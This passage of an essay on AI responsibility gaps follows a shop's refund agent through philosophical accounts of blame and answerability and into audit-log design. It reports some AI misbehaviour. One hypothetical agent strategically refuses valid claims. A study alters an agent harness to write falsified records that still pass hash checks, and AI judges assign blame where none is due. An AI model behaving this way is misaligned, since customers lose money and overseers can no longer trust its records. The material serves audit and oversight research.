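Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real gap is a lack of vulnerability to blame. Blame can make people more responsible because it affects them, but AI is immune to it, and the people behind an AI system are often well protected from those it harms. When an angry customer writes to the shop, the agent may be the only one to read the message. The shop could reduce this protection by making the manager who set up the agent answer some complaints personally.

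*Uncovering the gap* (2025) also argues that the problem comes down to an older one, either the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, or the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. If an organisation can deserve blame, the shop might be to blame for wrong denials even when none of its employees is. But nobody has solved the problem of many hands, and it gets worse when a provider and its engineers are involved as well as the shop's staff.

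Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about these gaps to say more clearly when they arise and why they would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give three reasons why they would be bad. People who can escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, victims are less likely to be compensated, and the public may look for a scapegoat. The first two worries are weaker in the shop's case, because the shop has to pay the refunds even if nobody is to blame.

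### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI leaves us with too much responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, which does not require fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck and still owes the parents an answer.

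With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up on a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both Carol and Dan owe the victims an answer, and so may the testers, regulators and designers. Kiener sees a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary. He suggests that one way out is for somebody to volunteer to answer for the crash.

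Kiener's argument succeeds for answerability, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. He accepts this, and asks why we would still need blame once everyone involved had given a proper answer. He also allows that blame may be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault. That is a good reason to keep records, since Carol and Dan may not know or admit what they did wrong. The second half of the dilemma is also less troubling in the shop's case than Kiener suggests. It is not arbitrary for the customer to start with the shop, since the shop took the money and has the file.

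### Could the machine be to blame?

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, reject Matthias's fourth step. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing for the same reasons. They argue that if indifference is enough to make Travis blameworthy, it is enough to make Tesber blameworthy too.

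They use "blame" to mean only judging the agent negatively and disapproving of what it did. Such blame does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification.

Even if they are right, the refund agent would usually escape blame, because misreading a delivery date is a mistake that shows no indifference to the customer. An agent that refused valid claims because it had learned that few customers complain would be more like Tesber. But blaming that agent would not excuse the manager who told it to keep refunds low and never checked how it did so. Kiener, drawing on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that one party's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. Firms may prefer people to think otherwise, since experiments suggest that many people are willing to blame machines.

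### What an audit of March changes about April

Suppose the shop starts using its agent on 1 March, after testing it on last year's claims. Customers have 30 days from delivery to return a product, but the agent counts from dispatch. The test did not reveal this, because last year the shop delivered everything on the day of dispatch. In January it switched to a courier that takes five days, so the agent now refuses valid claims made in the last five days of the return period. This fault causes 150 of the 200 wrong denials in March, and the other 50 are unrelated mistakes.

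Perhaps the shop should have thought of the new courier when it chose its test claims, in which case it was already at fault in March. But suppose even a careful manager would have missed the connection. On 1 April an employee reviews the March denials, finds the pattern and reports it to the manager.

Nobody is to blame for the 150 denials in March, even given the report, because nobody could have used then what the shop learned in April. The shop still owes those customers $75,000 and an explanation, and it can use the report to identify them. If it now knowingly leaves them unpaid, it commits a new wrong.

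Suppose the manager reads the report and changes nothing, and the agent wrongly denies another 150 claims in April for the same reason. The agent has behaved exactly as it did in March, but the manager now knows what is going wrong, which claims it affects and roughly how many customers will lose money. The manager can also prevent it by correcting the agent's instructions or having an employee check refusals in the last five days of the return period. Both conditions are met, so the manager is to blame for continuing to use the agent, even though the decision to start using it was reasonable.

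If the provider needs two weeks to correct the fault, the manager is not to blame for the wait. But the employee could check the affected refusals in the meantime, so the wait does not excuse wrongly denying another 75 claims.

After the review, the manager can predict that the 50 unrelated mistakes will be followed by about 50 more in April, but the report suggests no remedy except checking every refusal or giving up the agent. If the agent still makes far fewer mistakes than the clerks did, continuing to use it may be reasonable, and perhaps nobody is to blame for the unrelated mistakes in either month. Matthias's remark about statistics is more convincing here than for the other 150.

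Whether a second harm is "of the same kind" as the first therefore depends on how we describe the kind. The shop could foresee "a wrong denial" before it started, but could never foresee "the wrong denial of this customer's claim for this camera". A sensible description, such as "denials of valid claims made in the last five days of the return period", is specific enough to suggest a precaution that the shop could reasonably take.

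An audit provides knowledge but not control, and different people in an organisation may have each. The employee who finds the problem may have no power to change the agent, and the manager who has that power may never see the report. In that case, the blame may lie with whoever set up a review that nobody had to act on. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) discusses AI avatars that stand in for a particular person. Its conditions for holding that person responsible include understanding the system and having a right to veto what it does. A manager who reads about the denials a month later can no longer veto them, but may be able to prevent more.

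Learning of the fault may also make the provider blameworthy. Suppose the shop reports the fault on 1 April, the provider does not warn a second shop that uses the same agent, and the second shop's customers start losing money later that month. The second shop may be blameless because it has not seen this kind of harm before, but the provider already knew about the fault from the first case.

### The principal who does not look

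If reading the report exposes the manager to blame, it might seem safer not to commission one. Suppose twelve customers complain in March that the agent refused them too early, and attach the courier's receipts. The manager suspects a fault and tells the staff to leave the records alone until the summer. In April the manager can truthfully say that nobody at the shop knew what was wrong.

This is wilful ignorance, because the manager suspects the truth, could easily discover it, and avoids doing so to keep an excuse. The ignorance does not excuse the manager, because it results from a decision the manager had control over and knew enough to see the risk of. Köhler's account leads to the same conclusion, since he thinks users have a duty to learn about the risks of their instruments.

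It is less clear whether the manager who refuses to look is as blameworthy as one who reads the report and does nothing. The manager who refuses knows less, might have found an innocent explanation for the complaints, and might have corrected any fault that turned up. But a manager who was willing to correct a fault had good reason to look for it. When the suspicion is strong and an afternoon with twelve files would settle it, the two are almost equally blameworthy. The difference grows as the suspicion weakens or the search takes more work.

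A principal can miss a fault without avoiding the truth. A shop that receives no complaints, reviews a reasonable sample of denials and still misses the fault is like a driver who has her car checked regularly. A manager who never thinks of reviewing anything is careless, like a driver who never has her car checked, but not wilfully ignorant.

Being able to audit can therefore affect blame even if no audit takes place. When the shop has good records, its staff can easily find out what went wrong, which makes their ignorance harder to excuse. A manager who keeps no records so that there will be nothing to find has no better excuse than one who tells the staff not to look.

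## Whether responsibility can be taken on by accepting it

Nobody was to blame in March when the new courier led the agent to refuse 150 valid claims, but the shop's manager could still announce "I take full responsibility". Politicians and chief executives often say this, but it is hard to tell what it changes. People can change some obligations just by speaking. A promise obliges the speaker to keep it, and a patient's consent permits an operation that would otherwise be an assault. Philosophers call this ability a normative power, and they disagree about whether it extends to responsibility for what a machine does.

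### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior commander or politician can take on responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do by accepting it in advance. They agree with Sparrow that it is pointless to blame the weapon and unfair to blame a person who had no part in its decision. They call their solution a "blank check" because it settles who will be held responsible but not for how much.

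Anyone holding the office would have to sign, and would then be open to blame and punishment even if the agreement were their only link to the harm. The signer must be informed and free to refuse. If nobody will sign, the military should not use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, but they expect a commander who faced punishment to work hard to make sure the weapons operated acceptably.

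They support this with two comparisons. A patient who consents to treatment takes over some responsibility for its risks, and a ship captain's job includes accepting blame for what her officers do.

The comparison with consent is weak. A patient who agrees to an operation and suffers a known side effect has no complaint against a careful surgeon, but nobody thinks the patient is to blame for the side effect. The patient also accepted a risk to himself, whereas the commander would be accepting blame for harm to people who had not agreed to it.

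The captain is a better comparison, because taking the post gives her a duty to train and supervise her crew. If an officer she never trained runs the ship aground, she is to blame, and she would not have been if she had turned the post down. But if she trained him well and he lost concentration, it is much less clear that she did anything wrong. The navy might still end her career to make captains careful.

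### Two dilemmas

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that the blank check fails because it is a promise to accept blame. If the commander was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she was not, her agreement does not make blame fitting, just as it is not fitting to hate someone merely because he has declared himself hateful.

Kiener argues that blame requires a fault on all the main theories, whether they treat blame as a moral judgment, as resentment or as a change in a relationship. Without a fault, nothing would distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. Punishment requires a fault too, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as recording what he did.

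The captain's case shows that the second half of this dilemma needs a small qualification. Her acceptance was not redundant, because it created the duty that she later neglected. But she is to blame for the neglect, and signing would not have made her blameworthy if she had then done everything the post required.

Champagne and Tonkens might appeal to criminal law instead of morality, since a court can convict someone of a strict liability offence without proof of fault. Kiener's second dilemma is an objection to this move. Strict liability offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and they tend to place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. None of this applies to a commander convicted of a robot's war crime. The crime is grave, the stigma is severe, and she was using the weapon for her country and to protect its soldiers.

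The commander's agreement to take the risk does not settle these objections, because she agreed only once, when she took the post, and could not foresee what harm she would have to answer for. To give her real control, the military would have to let her accept or refuse responsibility while she is in command. But if she refused, the responsibility gap would stay open, so the discretion that makes the proposal fairer also makes it less likely to work.

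Champagne and Tonkens (2023) reply in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* that whoever vouches for a robot and switches it on is more than a bystander, because the robot would have done nothing without her and she knew it might do harm, even if she could not know what harm. They call this indirect fault and think it is enough to blame her if she accepted the blame in advance.

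But switching a system on only makes someone a cause of what it does. If doing so was reckless, that person deserves blame whether or not they declared themselves responsible. If it was reasonable, as when the shop replaced clerks who made five times as many mistakes, there is no fault, direct or indirect. Champagne and Tonkens also say that the person who vouches for the system has promised a happy outcome, which is closer to the truth. People can break promises without being at fault, though. A man who promises to collect a friend from the airport and gets stuck behind an accident owes her an explanation and perhaps the taxi fare, but she has no reason to blame him.

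### Accepting answerability instead

Kiener keeps the idea of a normative power but applies it to answerability, which does not require fault. On his account, people involved in an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm it does, before or after the harm happens. They then owe the victims an explanation, and may also owe them an apology, concern for how they are doing, and steps to prevent it from happening again.

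Kiener's main argument extends David Owens's theory of promising. According to Owens, promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help me move house, I can hold you to it or let you off. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an answer, so that their injury is more than an insurance claim, and they want to decide whether to insist on that answer. If nobody is already answerable, only someone who volunteers to be answerable can give them this.

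One objection is that the victims' need might already create the obligation, which would make volunteering pointless. Kiener replies that wanting someone to owe you something, however strongly, does not make them owe it. My neighbour cannot give me a duty to paint his house by wishing I had one. Even where need does create a duty, a declaration can make that duty more definite and let the victims know whom to ask.

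In his account, only people who took part in developing or using the system can accept answerability for it, and their acceptance is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more they contributed to it. Accepting answerability does not make them liable to blame or punishment. Since acceptance is usually voluntary, there may be no volunteers. An employer could reduce this problem by making acceptance of answerability a condition of certain jobs, which is easier to defend than requiring employees to accept punishment.

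Champagne and Tonkens object to people accepting responsibility after the event. They call such people martyrs and compare them to a Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. They add that accepting responsibility late deters nobody, because the harm has already happened. This is a good objection to accepting punishment late, but it has little force against a manager who explains to a customer in April why they were denied in March. Kiener's requirement of involvement already rules out the celebrity.

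Kiener has since changed the role of the declaration. In *AI and Responsibility*, he concedes that it is hard to believe responsibility can be created out of nothing. He now holds that many people are already answerable, and that one of them, by stepping forward, makes it fair for the victims to single him out. This version suits the shop better because the shop already owes its customers an explanation, and the manager, by making the declaration, is mainly telling them who will give it.

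### Sharing it out in medicine

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby would divide the task among several parties. In the case that opens *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which is more accurate than the radiologist, classifies the tumour as benign, and nobody can see how it reached that result. He defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient later dies of the cancer.

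Lang and colleagues recommend what the philosopher John Danaher calls responsibilization, in which people knowingly take on responsibility that is not strictly theirs. The hospital and its doctors would explain the system's recommendations to patients and answer for past harm. The developers would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. The radiologist might apologize to the patient, acknowledging that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and that he did grave harm by not recommending a biopsy. The hospital might help with the financial losses even if it does not regard the error as malpractice.

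Lang and colleagues argue that the people involved should take responsibility even though they are not to blame, because they all chose to use or supply a system that they knew would sometimes be wrong for reasons nobody could explain. They classify the choice of whether to take responsibility as "forced supererogation", the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's term for a situation in which a person must either do more than he could be blamed for omitting, or do something wrong but blameless.

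This is an odd description of a hospital that refuses to speak to the patient's family. Most people would blame the hospital for refusing, even if they did not blame it for the diagnosis. A simpler description is that the hospital already owes the family an answer and commits a new wrong by withholding it.

Lang and colleagues also allow people to say "it was my fault" to settle a matter, even if they are not convinced it was. This is risky because the family may conclude that the radiologist was careless and stop asking whether anyone else was. The radiologist can agree to answer for what happened without confessing to a fault he does not have.

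### What a declaration can create

| What someone accepts | Can saying so create it? | What they need to follow through |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | No, although accepting a role can create duties, and neglecting them is a fault | A fault to admit |
| Answerability | Yes, on Kiener's 2022 account, if they took part in developing or using the system; they may owe an answer already | Knowledge of what happened and of their own part in it |
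| Payment | Yes, and they need not have been involved | Money, and a way to find out who should get it |

Payment is the easiest of the three to take on. An insurer can promise to cover the shop's wrong denials without having met the manager or seen the agent, although contract law determines whether a court would enforce the promise. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that letting compensation replace punishment would bypass justice. That may be true of a massacre, but a customer who is missing $500 will usually care more about the money than about anyone's punishment. She may also want to know why the shop refused her.

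### Giving the account

The power to audit matters most for answerability. Someone who cannot find out what happened can still promise compensation, but cannot explain what happened.

Kiener points out that an answer need not be detailed. The faultless lorry driver might say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. But the driver was at the wheel, so he knows how fast he was going and when he braked. The shop's manager was not there when the agent refused the claim, so without a record, the manager would be guessing in saying "we did our best" about that claim.

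The manager can give part of an answer without any record of individual claims, by explaining why the shop chose the agent, how it tested the agent and what instructions it gave. To explain why the agent refused this customer, the manager needs the record of her claim, and even that might show only that the agent got the delivery date wrong, not why. Similarly, the radiologist can explain why he deferred to the AI but not why it classified the tumour as benign. Neither of them can provide the missing explanation just by accepting responsibility for it.

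A missing record does not cancel the obligation to explain. If a fire destroyed the files, the manager owes whatever explanation is still possible. If the shop never kept any, it is to blame for having so little to offer and still owes the explanation. So a manager who accepts answerability in advance also accepts a duty to keep records, just as someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat has to get the key.

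Someone who can give the account does not necessarily have a duty to accept responsibility. Suppose a storage company holds the shop's files and could work out why the agent refused each claim. The company may have to hand over the files, but it is a witness, so it would be strange for it to apologise for the refusals. Kiener thinks accepting answerability can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could respond meaningfully. Having the only good record may help meet the second condition, but only for someone who was already involved.

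Basing the duty on the ability alone also creates a practical problem, because a shop could escape the duty by keeping no records, and a careful shop would owe its customers more than a careless one. It is better to say that involvement creates the duty to answer, and that the record makes it possible to answer properly.

### "I take full responsibility"

Suppose the manager says this to customers in April, after the review of the March denials. One customer returned a camera 28 days after delivery, but the agent counted from dispatch, five days earlier, and treated her claim as three days late. The manager can explain the error to her, show her the dates, refund the $500 and say what the shop has changed. The shop can also write to the other 149 customers who lost money in the same way, including those who never complained.

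Now suppose the shop kept no record. The manager can apologise and offer to pay anyone who writes in. If 40 of the 200 customers wrongly refused in March do so, the shop pays them $20,000 and keeps the $80,000 it owes the others. It may also pay people whose claims were invalid, because it cannot tell which claims are valid. The manager cannot say what went wrong or whether it will happen again. The offer to pay is worth having, but calling it "full responsibility" is an exaggeration.

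The manager's declaration does not make the manager to blame for what happened in March, with or without the record. It also does not clear the provider or an employee who turns out to have been careless, so it is a poor reason to end the inquiry. Unless the manager has, or at least appears to have, authority to commit the shop's money, the customer has only the manager's personal promise.

Accepting responsibility can have more effect if the manager does it before the agent starts work. An employee who later finds a fault will know where to send the report, and the manager will have a duty to read it. A manager who leaves the report unopened is to blame for what the agent does next.

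## Keeping a record that can support a verdict

A manager who promises to answer for the refund agent needs a record of every claim, detailed enough to show what the agent did and whether it broke a rule. Nian and colleagues work out what such a record requires by starting from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. A full verdict has five parts, each of which depends on a different condition: what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence.

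| Condition | Auditor's question | How the shop's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a refusal but not the dates behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the agent's earlier attempt to approve the refund |
| Policy checkability | Did the act comply? | It lacks a date that the returns policy depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the last agent in a chain but not who gave it the task |
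| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | An employee can change an entry without anyone noticing |

Nian and colleagues treat all five of these conditions as necessary because any one can fail while the other four hold. They do not formally prove that the five are enough, and they leave each organisation to decide how complete its record must be.

### A sample entry

A good entry for the camera claim that the agent refused in March as three days late might look like this:

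| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 31,407; 10 March 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Claim | Camera, $500, order 88120 |
| Acting system | Refund agent, version 3.2, and the version of the provider's model |
| Acting for | The shop, under permission P-12, which the manager granted on 1 March |
| Permitted acts | Approve or refuse claims of up to $1,000 |
| Task received from | Claim form on the shop's website |
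| Rule in force | Returns policy, version 7: 30 days from delivery |
| Data retrieved | Dispatch 5 February; delivery 10 February; return 10 March |
| Calculation | 5 February to 10 March: 33 days |
| Result | Refused as late; email sent to customer |
| Earlier attempts | None |
| Human approval | None required |
| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e… |
| Hash of this entry | a94f… |
| Signature | Logging service, key 4 |

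An employee who reads this can find the mistake in a minute, because the policy counts from delivery and the calculation starts at dispatch. The last three lines protect the entry against later changes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guides call for similar fields, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised it and the result of any policy check. The guides also say the system should write the entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it after the task ends.

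Nian and colleagues measure a log's coverage separately from its detail, or fidelity. Suppose the shop's log has a line for each of the month's 100,000 claims, but each line holds only three of the twelve fields needed to reconstruct the decision. The log then has 100% coverage but only 25% fidelity. Its coverage would look impressive, but the log would be of little use to the customer with the camera.

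The line for earlier attempts can reveal causes that the final decision doesn't show. Suppose the agent had first approved the refund, a spending check had blocked the payment, and the agent had then refused the claim as late. An auditor who saw only the refusal would look for a mistake about dates and miss the spending check. The word "None" is useful too, since a blank could mean either that there were no earlier attempts or that nobody recorded them. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run to tell these apart, but they consider the problem unsolved.

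### How one missing field blocks a verdict

Suppose the shop's log had never included delivery dates. Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor can decide from a record whether an agent complied with a rule only if the record preserves, for the relevant steps, every field the rule depends on. If even one is missing, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

The proof takes two lines, and Nian and colleagues admit the result is not deep. It matters in practice because a log uses the same fields for every entry, so logging more events cannot make up for a missing field. Without delivery dates, the shop cannot check the 30-day rule for any customer. It also cannot enforce a one-week limit after delivery for reporting transit damage, or tell when a warranty that starts on delivery began.

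A reviewer can sometimes judge a claim without the missing date. A camera that comes back 90 days after dispatch is late unless the parcel spent two months in the post. But the claims the shop got wrong in March were for items that came back 31 to 35 days after dispatch, and whether those were late depends on the missing date.

A verdict of "undecidable" is not a finding against the agent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends reporting the lost or missing record as a separate failure of record-keeping, and naming the record that would have settled the question. Here that record exists, because the courier knows when it delivered each parcel. Zhao also wants organisations to fix four things before anyone opens the log: the policy and its version, the acts and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our refund agent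 is fair" specifies none of these, whereas someone could check the claim that "every refusal for lateness that the agent issued in March complied with version 7 of the returns policy". Even where the law requires logs, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, it does not spell out such claims for the organisation.

### Naming the principal and the agent

If the refund agent logs in to the shop's order system with the manager's password, the system will record that the manager refused the claim. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), service logs often don't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

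The remedy is a credential that identifies both the manager and the agent. The agent presents a token instead of a password. The token is a small signed file that the order system can check. Its "sub" (subject) field identifies the person who delegated the authority, and its "act" (actor) field identifies the software using it. The order system can then record that refund agent 3.2 refused the claim on the manager's authority. If the manager refused the claim personally, the token would not list an actor.

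A token shows that the agent had permission, but not that a person approved a particular act. Zhao imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's log records a user clicking a confirmation button, but the server that issues the firm's permissions has a complete log with no permission covering that email. The email therefore broke the policy, since the only evidence of approval came from the agent's own interface. Even a proper permission would not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

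The audit trail often breaks when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the refund agent asks a logistics company's agent for the delivery date, and that agent queries the courier's database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that in such handoffs the first agent tends to summarise the task, so the second receives only part of it and then uses a credential that identifies the program it runs on but not the original user. The courier can tell that the logistics company's software made a query, but not that it concerned a refund or that the shop had asked. *AIP* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the two most widely used protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, neither of which can record that one agent delegated a task to another.

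Engineers can put one actor field inside another, so that a token lists everyone who has handled the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that such a list does not limit what anyone on it may do. The logistics agent needs to read one delivery date, and should not inherit the power to refuse refunds. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a new token for each hand-off. Each token names the giver and receiver, describes the task, lists the permitted acts, expires at a set time and contains a hash of the previous token. The first giver must be a human user. An auditor could then follow the chain from the courier's database back to the manager.

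Proposals of this kind are still new, and they work only if every company in the chain adopts them. Withdrawing authority is also difficult. South warns that if the manager cancels the first agent's permission, there may be no immediate way to cancel the permissions other agents have already derived from it.

### Chaining and signing the entries

A record that names everyone correctly is still poor evidence if someone can change it without being noticed. The usual protection relies on hashes, which are short codes that a standard formula computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

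To chain the entries, the logging software computes each new hash from the text of the new entry together with the hash of the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Each hash therefore depends on everything that came before it. Suppose that in April an employee wants the shop's figures to look better and changes the second of three entries from "refused" to "withdrawn by customer". An auditor recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. (The hashes here have four characters, but a common kind has 64.)

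| Entry | Text after the change | Hash stored in March | Hash recomputed in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 101 approved | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Claim 102 withdrawn by customer | b27c | 60d1 |
| 3 | Claim 103 approved | 91e4 | c8a5 |

The mismatch begins at the second entry. If the employee also replaces the stored hash of that entry with 60d1, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored hash depended on b27c. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every later hash in the log.

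Someone who controls the whole log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, adds that such a person can also cut entries off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries. If the shop emails both to its accountant every night, anyone at the shop who rewrites March's entries in April will produce a log that doesn't match what the accountant received.

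A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the entry. The logging service signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. An employee who edits the log without the key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered entry. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a related method, which mixes a secret key into each hash. In 500 trials that edited, deleted, reordered or forged entries in short logs, the check detected the tampering every time, as expected when the attacker lacks the key. A shop owner who has the key could sign a false history, so the accountant's copy is still worth having.

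### What a valid signature leaves open

Hashes and signatures can show whether an entry was changed after the software wrote it, but not whether it was true to begin with. If the agent's log wrongly gives the delivery date as 5 February, the signature on that entry will still be valid.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the program that runs a coding agent and writes its log, added a hash chain, and altered the program to keep false records. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

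Records can also omit actions without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked actions that the model had requested. When the model requested several actions at once, for example, the program rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining entries were accurate, and nothing in the record indicated a gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging system, excludes completeness from its goals because a recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

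In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing a record with a second log detected alterations far better than careful reading did. They made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered them. The most reliable model noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The researchers also kept their own log of what passed between the program, the model and the computer it was working on, and checked the record and the log against each other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

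The shop already has several possible second writers. The courier records deliveries, the payment company records refunds, and the email provider records messages. The shop has to choose the right one for each question. The courier can show that the camera arrived on 10 February, but it has no record of refusals. The payment company has no record of a refusal that the agent never logged. To find one, the shop would have to compare the claims customers submitted with the decisions in the log.

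Zhao proves that this need is unavoidable under a simple model in which the audited party can omit its own actions but independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. If an unlogged violation could have happened without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm that every act complied. Disproving compliance is much easier, since one camera, with the shop's refusal and the courier's receipt, is enough to show that not every refusal in March followed the policy. To show that there were no other violations, the shop needs evidence about every refusal that month.

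### Finding the cause when several agents took part

Even a true and complete record may leave it unclear which step caused the harm. Suppose one agent reads the claim, another checks the dates, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth decides. Researchers call the task of finding the source of a failure in such a run "failure attribution".

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which uses failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Methods are scored on agent accuracy, which measures how often they name the right agent, and step accuracy, which measures how often they find the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is more lenient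 because an agent may act many times and only one of those acts may be the mistake.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites best early scores of 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Du and Chen's own tests of three versions of the approach, using Qwen2.5-72B, scored 41% to 51% for agents and 26% to 34% for steps. Models have improved a lot since Qwen2.5, so these figures probably understate what a reviewer could achieve now. But a shop that relied on a method this inaccurate would correct the wrong agent about half the time.

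Some failures have no single correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps several expert views of the same failure, with the reasons for each. Another recent benchmark, Who&When Pro, includes both natural failures and errors that researchers planted. *BLADE* (2026) reports experiments on Who&When Pro that removed the data revealing where the planted errors were and gave no method the correct answer to the task.

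Du and Chen's system, Audita, changes the record as well as the method of reading it. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect it intends. After a failure, the software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and reruns the events to check. Each cause gets a grade:

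grade = 1 / (number of messages changed + number of other messages held fixed for the test)

If the date agent alone caused the refusal, its grade is 1. If both the date agent and the fraud agent wrongly recommended refusal, and either recommendation was enough, the test has to change both, so each agent gets ½. A method that must name one culprit cannot represent this split. Audita also reports separately whether each agent broke a rule assigned to it, because an agent can contribute to a harm while doing everything it was told to do.

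Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, with three sets of 480 cases. They measured each method's error as the distance between its grades and the correct ones. An AI judge that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589, and the version of Audita that worked without the correct answers had an error of 0.159. A method that divides credit using a formula from game theory had an error of 0.223, and it beat Audita on the smallest model tested.

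They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents based on 42 reports of real robot accidents. Audita made no errors on the main test cases, but the benchmark defines the correct answer in much the same way as Audita calculates it, which makes the result less impressive. The results for the AI judges are more informative. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, the judges blamed someone every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, so a shop that asks an AI model which agent is to blame can expect it to name one even when none is.

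Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun events. On the ordinary logs of Who&When, which nobody can rerun, it identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the AI judges. A shop that rents its model may be unable to repeat a run exactly, in which case it would have to repeat the run many times and compare the results. Audita also misses whatever happens outside the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents to an unrecorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone innocent.

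The verdicts also depend on the rules someone assigned to each agent. Changing only those rules changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. "Culpable" here means that a component caused harm by breaking its rules. This doesn't determine whether a person at the shop deserves blame for writing poor rules, and Du and Chen present their results as evidence for human and legal judgment, not a replacement for it.

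### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the refund agent why it refused the camera may not reveal the actual reason. If the manager asks in April, the model writes a new explanation based on whatever the manager shows it. It may have no access to what happened in March beyond the log the manager is already reading. Even an explanation the agent wrote at the time is only another output of the system under investigation, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the refusal.

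Readers tend to give such explanations too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and quote the evidence for their conclusions. The models named the underlying fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words. A reviewer can therefore find the right answer but be unable to prove it to a customer who disputes it.

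The shop can test an explanation by changing the facts. It could rerun the camera claim with the dispatch date moved from 5 to 9 February, so that the count from dispatch is 29 days instead of 33. If the agent now approves the refund, and changing the delivery date alone makes no difference, the agent was counting from dispatch, whatever reason it gave. Its explanation may still have helped by suggesting which date to change.

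### What current systems record, and what it costs

Few agents come with records of this quality. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Nian and colleagues offer less direct evidence from a security scan of six prominent open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 findings, including 269 rated critical, and 64% of the 617 concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Though these are security weaknesses rather than gaps in the logs, a record is hard to trust if an attacker can control the system that produces it.

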